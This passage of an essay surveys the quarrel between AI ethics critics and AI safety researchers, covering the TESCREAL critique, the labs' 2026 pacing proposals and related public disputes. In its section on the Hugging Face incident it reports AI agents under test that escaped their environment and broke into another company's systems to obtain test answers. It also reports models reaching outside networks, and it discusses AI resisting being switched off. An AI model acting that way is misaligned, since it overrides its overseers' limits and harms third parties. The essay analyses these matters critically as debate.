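Crary worries that rich donors decide which problems count as important, with the help of tax breaks and little accountability to voters. That is a good reason to scrutinize the research they pay for, but it applies to philanthropy generally. Crary compares longtermist donors to older foundations, including Ford and Rockefeller, which both helped fund DAIR. Donors also don't always get research that suits their businesses. The Future of Life Institute published the March 2023 pause letter, whose demands applied to OpenAI, a company Musk had co-founded.

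### Eugenics and the argument from ancestry

Gebru and Torres's acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, and several of the other movements grew out of transhumanism. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularized the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and class prejudice remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to evade accountability.

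Crary recounts that Bostrom joined the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist group, as a graduate student and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2003 Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste", which argues on utilitarian grounds that reducing risks to space colonization should be a top priority. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement a "Trojan horse" that presents transhumanism first as humanitarian aid and then as protection against existential risk.

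The origins of effective altruism are disputed. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, which discusses a book that Crary co-edited, traces the movement to charity evaluators in the mid-2000s that looked for ways to help people already alive. In 2023 Crary described longtermism as an "outgrowth" of effective altruism, but the 2026 talk puts longtermism first. Both accounts are partly right, because Bostrom's ideas are older than the organized movement, and many of its early members cared mostly about global poverty. The Trojan horse charge is harder to sustain, because it requires evidence that the leaders meant to deceive people, but their shared mailing lists and donors show only that they knew one another.

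The usual reply to the eugenics charge is that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of correlation. Researchers who test algorithms for racial bias use statistics that Galton and other eugenicists helped create, and nobody thinks this discredits the researchers' findings.

The TESCREAL label also groups people who disagree on the main question of whether AI research should continue. Yudkowsky wants it stopped, by airstrikes on data centers if necessary, while self-described accelerationists want it to go faster. Singer is an effective altruist who rejects longtermism's priorities. Many people who fear AI, such as Senator Sanders, have no evident connection to any of the seven movements.

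Critics have also quoted selectively. In a 2021 essay for *Aeon*, Torres quoted Bostrom as making the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", but left out the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians", which show that Bostrom was describing what follows from one moral theory.

An idea's origins matter when an old assumption still affects the argument. Bostrom's original definition of existential risk includes threats to humanity's potential to develop into something posthuman. A peaceful, comfortable world that gave up on that ambition might therefore count as a catastrophe. People who don't share the ambition have no reason to accept this, though they can still fear extinction.

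Crary also cites a 2013 thesis in which the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that saving lives in rich countries was substantially more important for the long-run future than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries were more innovative and productive. Beckstead later added a note saying that lives in rich countries are not intrinsically more valuable and that public health should generally give priority to worse-off countries. Crary replies that Beckstead has never disavowed the reasoning. This is a much better criticism than the one about ancestry, because the ugly conclusion comes from the longtermist method.

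Gebru and Torres's strongest point, which also doesn't depend on eugenics, is that engineers can test a system with a defined purpose against that purpose, but can't do this for a system that is supposed to do everything. They therefore recommend building AI for specific tasks. Critical AI's teaching guide similarly favors specialized tools. Many safety researchers also worry that nobody can test a general system adequately, and they conclude that such a system is dangerous.

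### Is AI safety a closed community?

A different criticism concerns how AI safety researchers form their beliefs. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues analyze four parts of the field: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They find that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a network that shares moral convictions and standards of evidence. How the community recruits members and how it produces knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer might find the field through a forum, get career advice from one of the community's organizations, and enter a competition that its donors fund and its members judge. Members later take jobs in companies, universities and policy groups, so the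 community's ideas reach people who have never read its forums.

This is a weakness, since people who read the same forums and depend on the same donors can easily mistake agreement for evidence. But the study is qualitative and doesn't measure how often the community rejects good outside criticism or whether the community's forecasts are worse than other people's. The forums also host dissent, including the attack on strong longtermism described above.

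The critics, like the people they criticize, form a tight community. Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper. On *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a Tech Policy Press podcast about the special issue, one participant said that the issue brought together papers that had not found another venue, and that contributors helped review one another's work. These ties are a reason to judge both groups by their arguments rather than to dismiss the papers.

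Crary makes the stronger claim that "AI safety" excludes AI ethics, and that people who warn of doom often try to block rules on other harms. Crary cites a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, that issues such as racial justice were not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over. But Hinton was ranking the dangers, which isn't the same as opposing regulation. Policy from late 2023, when extinction was prominent in the news, is mixed evidence for Crary's claim. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit, three of the four roundtables about risks dealt with subjects close to existential risk.

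### What the labs gain from talking about safety

Tech leaders have welcomed longtermism. Kessler (2024) describes it in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time* as an important source of ideology for the industry's elite. In 2022 Musk called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy" and linked to "Astronomical Waste" as probably the most important paper ever written.

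The critics' most damaging historical argument is that worrying about AGI helped to start the race to build it, and that each new lab that promised to be more careful added a competitor. According to Salon (2024), people who now warn of doom founded some of the AI companies, provided early money for others, and popularized the idea of AGI in books and at conferences. Tallinn, for instance, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. Crary describes how one lab after another promised to do better. Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI to develop AGI for all humanity, Dario Amodei and others left it to found Anthropic, and Musk later launched xAI "to build a good AGI".

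This history is a good reason to doubt that founding another lab will make AI safer. It doesn't show that the founders were wrong about the danger, and it is hard to know how fast the technology would have developed without them.

Critics also suspect the labs of seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. A mandatory $20 million safety audit would be a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would take a fifth of the revenue of one with $100 million. A large company might therefore welcome the audit as a way to keep smaller rivals out.

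The labs' 2026 proposals are a better test of this suspicion than their earlier, vaguer warnings. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many signatories presumably own shares in their employers, so they have a financial interest in the outcome. But a slowdown could cost them money, and they asked for ways to control the pace of the whole industry, not for licenses or audits that would burden small competitors.

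Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law for frontier labs that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

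Part of this plan fits the theory of regulatory capture. Assessments and evaluators are expensive, and Anthropic can afford them more easily than a new company trying to reach the frontier. The waiting period fits the theory less well, because it would first delay whichever lab was ahead, and competitors could use those months to catch up. It would also be odd for a company that only wanted to protect its lead to ask that the government be able to stop a training run. Much would depend on the details, especially who sets the thresholds and whether the evaluators answer to the government or to the lab.

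David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Critics on the left make a similar charge but want a different remedy. Sacks speaks for an administration that opposes robust regulation of AI. Goodlad complained to University of California Press that the most vocal "tech oligarchs" want to "forestall regulation", and Critical AI's guide defended California's SB 1047. Critics on the left therefore have little reason to welcome the charge from Sacks, whose position would leave the companies with fewer rules of any kind.

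OpenAI's proposal deserves more suspicion on this point. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a lab should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). When competitors agree to hold back a product, they may be behaving responsibly or running a cartel, and outsiders can't easily tell which. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. The labs evidently don't have a common plan for regulating themselves, since four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

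The complaint that safety language legitimizes the race still applies under all of these proposals. Amodei opposes a general pause, and the November plan would let Anthropic keep building stronger models as long as it passed the tests and waited out the delays.

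## Exchanges with safety researchers and the dispute of 2026

A search found no direct exchange about existential risk between Critical AI and safety researchers, such as a joint panel, a published reply or a review of a safety researcher's book. One may still exist in an issue of the journal or in something an editor wrote elsewhere. The arguments below are therefore mostly between the wider camps, though several people on the journal's masthead took part under their own names.

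### Near misses

Critical AI has reviewed at least one book that discusses extinction, *AI Snake Oil* by Narayanan and Kapoor. In November 2025 the journal announced on Mastodon that Aarthi Vadde had reviewed it together with Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*. *AI Snake Oil* has a chapter on whether advanced AI is an existential threat, but Narayanan and Kapoor are skeptics, and Narayanan is one of the journal's associate editors.

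On Bluesky, the journal has mostly argued with the press. That same month, Critical AI complained that two *New York Times* reporters had confused a searchable database of political information with ChatGPT. It also called an essay on machine consciousness "shallow" for relying on the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to see a mind in a chatbot. Neither complaint was about losing control of AI. Goodlad seems open to a wider conversation, and told University of California Press that it would be "amazing" if technologists joined the discussion of language models on the publisher's blog.

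The closest thing to a direct exchange comes from a faculty group in North Carolina that is not part of the Rutgers initiative. In *An Announcement*, Theodora (2026) explained that the group was renaming itself the AAUP-NC Critical AI Policy Project, and recommended the Rutgers teaching guide. Two weeks later, the project published *We Can Totally Just Unplug It, and Also We Should* (2026), a reply to a video by the safety researcher Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky.

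The reply starts with "general intelligence", the single capacity that some psychologists use to explain why students who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The group considers this a fiction that survived largely because of eugenics. Well-resourced schools tend to have good teachers in every subject, which could produce the same pattern of scores. The group says it is not accusing Soares of eugenicist beliefs, but it thinks fears of machines "getting smarter" by themselves depend on the concept of general intelligence.

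The danger Soares describes probably doesn't depend on whether a common factor explains human test scores. It requires a system with many abilities. A company could train one system separately in programming, persuasion and biology, and it would be good at all three even if no common factor connected them.

### The pause letter and the "Stochastic Parrots" authors

The best-known exchange between the camps took place in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its first sentence warned that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks to society, and the first source it cited was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots".

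The paper's listed authors, Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, answered within days in a statement on DAIR's website. Bender and Mitchell are on the journal's masthead, but the journal did not issue the statement. The four objected that the letter credited software with "powerful digital minds" and drew attention to an imagined apocalypse. They argued that the harms they had written about came from decisions by people and companies, so they wanted rules on transparency, accountability and the treatment of workers.

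Their complaint was reasonable. Their paper argues that large language models are risky for society, but also that the models don't understand language, which makes it an odd source for a warning about machines that rival people. Still, the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. The four authors endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, including a system for marking synthetic media, which they said they had proposed themselves in 2021. The letter also asked for outside audits and legal liability for harm caused by AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold companies accountable without something similar.

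### Häggström's case for an alliance

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) tries to explain why the two camps quarrel. He found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp, though he had expected them from both. Safety researchers rarely minded ethicists' work, but they were annoyed to hear that their own work was harmful and ought to stop.

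Häggström responds to the charge of distraction by suggesting that alarm about extinction might make people care more about AI's effects in general, including bias and privacy. He cites two early studies. Grunewald found that several measures of attention to AI ethics rose substantially in 2023 after that spring's open letters. In Friedrich's experiment, people who had first read about AI safety showed more support for dealing with ethical problems.

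Neither result is conclusive. ChatGPT's popularity could have raised interest in both subjects at once, and support in an experiment isn't the same as funding. But the studies give critics reason not to treat the distraction as obvious. Funding may follow a different pattern from attention. AlgorithmWatch reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. If the foundation would otherwise have spent that money on malaria or pandemics, research on algorithmic discrimination lost no funding as a result.

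For Häggström the more important question is whether the risk is real. Whittaker, an associate editor of *Critical AI*, has called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If so, ethicists are right to want the money spent elsewhere. Häggström gives an argument with three premises:

1. It is possible to build a machine far better than people at the mental tasks needed to take control of the world.
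2. Somebody could build it fairly soon.
3. Unless its makers take great care, it may have goals that conflict with human welfare.

He supports the first by noting that evolution produced human intelligence through a crude search and is unlikely to have found the best possible design. The third rests on two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system can have almost any final goal, however pointless. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals require similar means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would still have a reason to resist anyone who tried to stop it.

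The second premise looks stronger than it did in 2024. The third is still the most open to dispute, and Häggström concedes that nobody has strictly proved it. The theory also describes an idealized agent, and only testing can show whether a system trained on human writing will behave like one.

Häggström's argument is weaker when he speculates about why ethicists remain unconvinced. He suggests that people used to seeing society as a conflict between privileged and marginalized groups struggle with a danger that would kill everyone equally. That may describe some of them, but like dismissing a warning because of who profits from it, it doesn't address whether their arguments are sound.

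His complaint about quotation is stronger. Gebru and Torres quote Hinton as ranking machine takeover above bias and discrimination, but they cut the end of the sentence, where he says those problems are happening now and need urgent attention.

Häggström still accepts the core longtermist argument but thinks his fellow safety researchers should use it less in public, because talk of people living in a million years makes the danger sound remote. He wants the two camps to unite against accelerationists, who fear regulation more than either kind of harm. Torres has argued for grouping safety researchers with accelerationists, since both movements have TESCREAL roots and would build superintelligence once they thought it safe. This is true of some safety researchers, but an ally who wants to stop dangerous projects now is useful even if the alliance later breaks up.

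### How much evidence a large risk needs

Critics often say that an extraordinary claim such as extinction needs extraordinary evidence. The philosopher Huw Price argues nearly the reverse in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), an article about public discussion of risk. He says that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. You might accept a 1% chance that your toaster will burn the bread, but you would unplug it if there were a 1% chance that it would burn down the house.

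Suppose a safety inspector investigates any hazard with an expected toll of at least one death. By that rule, a fault that could kill 100 people is worth investigating if its probability is 1%, and one that could kill 8 billion is worth investigating at one in 8 billion. Nobody can distinguish odds that small from zero, so the rule has the same problem there as Pascal's mugging. The rule is much more useful at probabilities of 1% or 0.1%, where a critic would need good evidence to be confident that the true figure is lower.

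The low bar applies only to investigating a danger. Closing an industry is expensive, so proposing it requires a stronger case. But even the modest case for investigation poses a problem for Goodlad's 2023 remark about "far-fetched" risks. Ignoring a risk of this size is justified only if it is extremely far-fetched, and showing that requires at least some of the research the critics want less of.

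### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, and this was the first publicly known attack that AI agents had both designed and carried out. The column's writer, who disclosed being engaged to an Anthropic employee, accused people of refusing to face what the incident implied.

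Other companies soon made similar announcements. The technology ethicist Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, lists further disclosures by OpenAI on 16 September and by Google two days later. The Canadian writer Leigh Phillips, in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), adds that Anthropic and Meta admitted that their models had escaped containment and reached outside networks during tests.

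The incidents offer support to both camps. An ethicist can describe them as negligence by companies that ran risky tests without proper containment and left others to deal with the damage. That description is accurate, and it is also what safety researchers had been worrying about. A system that breaks into another company's network on its own can clearly do more than imitate text. But Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports a distinction by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control. The OpenAI agents belong in the first group. Their behavior is evidence that such systems can pursue a task by means nobody authorized, but much weaker evidence that one would fight to survive.

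Critical AI is connected to the incident through Mitchell, whose affiliation is listed on the journal's masthead as Hugging Face. Goodlad wrote about the incident in "Intromaxxing", the introduction to the October 2026 issue. Critical AI's *SNEAK PREVIEW* (2026) announced on 14 September that the essay discusses current events, from a craze for "token-maxxing" to "the news cycle still surrounding the HuggingFace hack". The announcement does not indicate whether Goodlad thinks the incident revealed a danger, an exaggeration, or both.

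### A resignation and an estimate

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a young researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%.

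Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment about systems that don't exist yet. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that Hubinger considers current models low-risk. Nobody can check such an estimate against a record of past extinctions, and a well-informed colleague might say 1% or 50%. But the subject would still be important unless the estimate were very low.

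Some humanities scholars were suspicious of the timing. Open Humanities Press' *It's the End of the World as We Know It* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and asked whether the alarm was hype or coincidence. The science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story the industry had imposed. The suspicion is more plausible for Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, than for Coxon, who gave up a job there to accuse the company of recklessness.

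### Seymour and Phillips in Jacobin

The socialist magazine *Jacobin* then published two opposing essays on consecutive days. The first was *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by the British writer Richard Seymour, and the second was by Phillips. Both discuss criti-hype, a term coined by Vinsel, an associate editor of *Critical AI*.

In his most interesting argument, Seymour writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat. He describes it as a fixed function that runs when somebody uses it. Researchers may say that a model "wants" something because this helps them predict its output, but in his view they are only describing a regularity that engineers produced. He argues that proponents of the AI takeover theory treat this description as a cause without saying so, and then assume that a figurative goal will generate further goals, such as self-preservation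 and the control of resources.

This is a good warning against careless language. But a thermostat turns on the heating and a guided missile follows its target without needing an inner life. Seymour's "fixed function" also describes a single run of a model, while an agent runs the model repeatedly, keeps notes, and adjusts its plan to the results. The Hugging Face incident is a fairly direct counterexample to his claim about further goals, because the agents entered another company's systems as a step toward a good test result, though nobody had asked them to. Whether agents will adopt self-preservation in the same way is a separate question, and Seymour is right that we can't settle it by using the word "goal".

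His second argument concerns motives. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and he explains why people would keep building something they think might kill everyone. In his account, "the risk is the justification": if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will. This is a convincing account of how the labs think, and it is more generous than the essay's headline. It also weakens the charge of salesmanship, because sincere belief in a danger differs from a pitch to investors, even when that belief helps raise money.

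Phillips grants that skepticism is understandable after the fuss over cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and lists failed predictions of doom, including overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, and black holes from the Large Hadron Collider. But Phillips points out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, there is a wolf, and the false alarms leave the villagers unprepared for it. The sensible response is to examine each new piece of evidence. Y2K supports this argument better than Phillips acknowledges, since the date bug was real and programmers spent years fixing it.

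To answer the claim that alarm about AI serves the industry, Phillips also points to concern outside it. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned that AI could endanger banks' infrastructure, and Britain's AI Security Institute now concentrates on cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. These examples show that serious worry isn't confined to people who sell AI, but they offer less support for fears of extinction, since a banking crisis is a different kind of disaster. Phillips recognizes this and argues that a reader can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still think it far more dangerous than Bender and Hanna allow.

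Phillips makes the stronger argument because the essay 

focuses on what the systems have done, while Seymour tries to settle too much by analyzing a word. The magazine didn't take a side. It had already published the journalist Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), which treats existential risk as real and the industry's concentrated power as the obstacle to managing it. A week after Phillips's essay, Branko Marcetic replied in *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that overstated claims had encouraged the use of unreliable AI in war and health care.

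### Positions between the camps

Torres is the clearest example of someone who belongs to neither camp. Torres is one of longtermism's harshest critics, yet in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying "extremely dangerous technologies" without the public's consent. These views are consistent, because a person can reject the duty to create trillions of future people and still object to being put in danger by an AI company.

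Hendrycks, a prominent figure in AI safety whose center organized the 2023 extinction statement, has moved in the other direction. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Crary and Torres have long said that this kind of moral calculation is dangerous. Hendrycks reaches a similar conclusion because he fears extinction, which suggests that the critics were wrong to treat utilitarian philosophy and the fear of extinction as a single position.

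Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on systems such as nuclear plants, holds a different middle position. In that field, "safety" has had a settled meaning for decades. Engineers specify what a system is for and where it will run, list the ways it could cause harm, and show that the chance of each is below a limit society has accepted. In a 2023 paper on risk assessment, Khlaaf proposed applying this method to AI by first defining the conditions a system is meant to operate in. A model sold for every purpose has no such conditions, which is the problem Gebru and Torres raised about general AI.

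Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI labs and safety organizations have replaced these methods with vague substitutes. They also argued that speculation about existential risk and an arms race with China has helped justify putting unreliable models into military systems. Their criticism of the labs' methods is strong, and many safety researchers would welcome nuclear-style standards. But engineers set those limits partly by studying past failures. The method is therefore harder to apply to new kinds of failure, though that is no reason to assume they won't happen.

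### Shared policy ground

Outside testing is the easiest measure for both camps to support. Auditors looking for racial bias and auditors looking for dangerous hacking skills run different tests, but both need a company to give them access to its model. California's SB 1047 combined outside audits with state power to sue over serious harm. Critical AI's teaching guide defended the bill, and the political arm of Hendrycks's center co-sponsored it.

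A newer bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require developers to publish safety cases, report critical incidents and undergo audits, according to Astral Codex Ten. A safety case, which comes from the kind of engineering Khlaaf defends, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The bill's sponsors have also repeatedly proposed that federal law override state AI laws. This could divide the bill's potential supporters, since states have passed many of the existing rules on discrimination and chatbots.

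Liability is also popular with both camps, but it suits the ethics camp better. A court can make a company compensate the family of a user its chatbot harmed, and the prospect of paying may make other companies more careful. No court would exist after human extinction, so people who fear extinction want the government to be able to stop a dangerous system before anyone finishes building it.

The camps disagree most about that kind of power. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. In a statement from his office, Sanders said that humanity's future must not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", language close to Goodlad's own. But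 a ban on superintelligence makes sense only if somebody might build it, which Bender and Hanna doubt. Critics who share their view would rather restrict the systems already in offices, schools and hospitals, and they worry that a law against an imaginary machine would not cover those systems.
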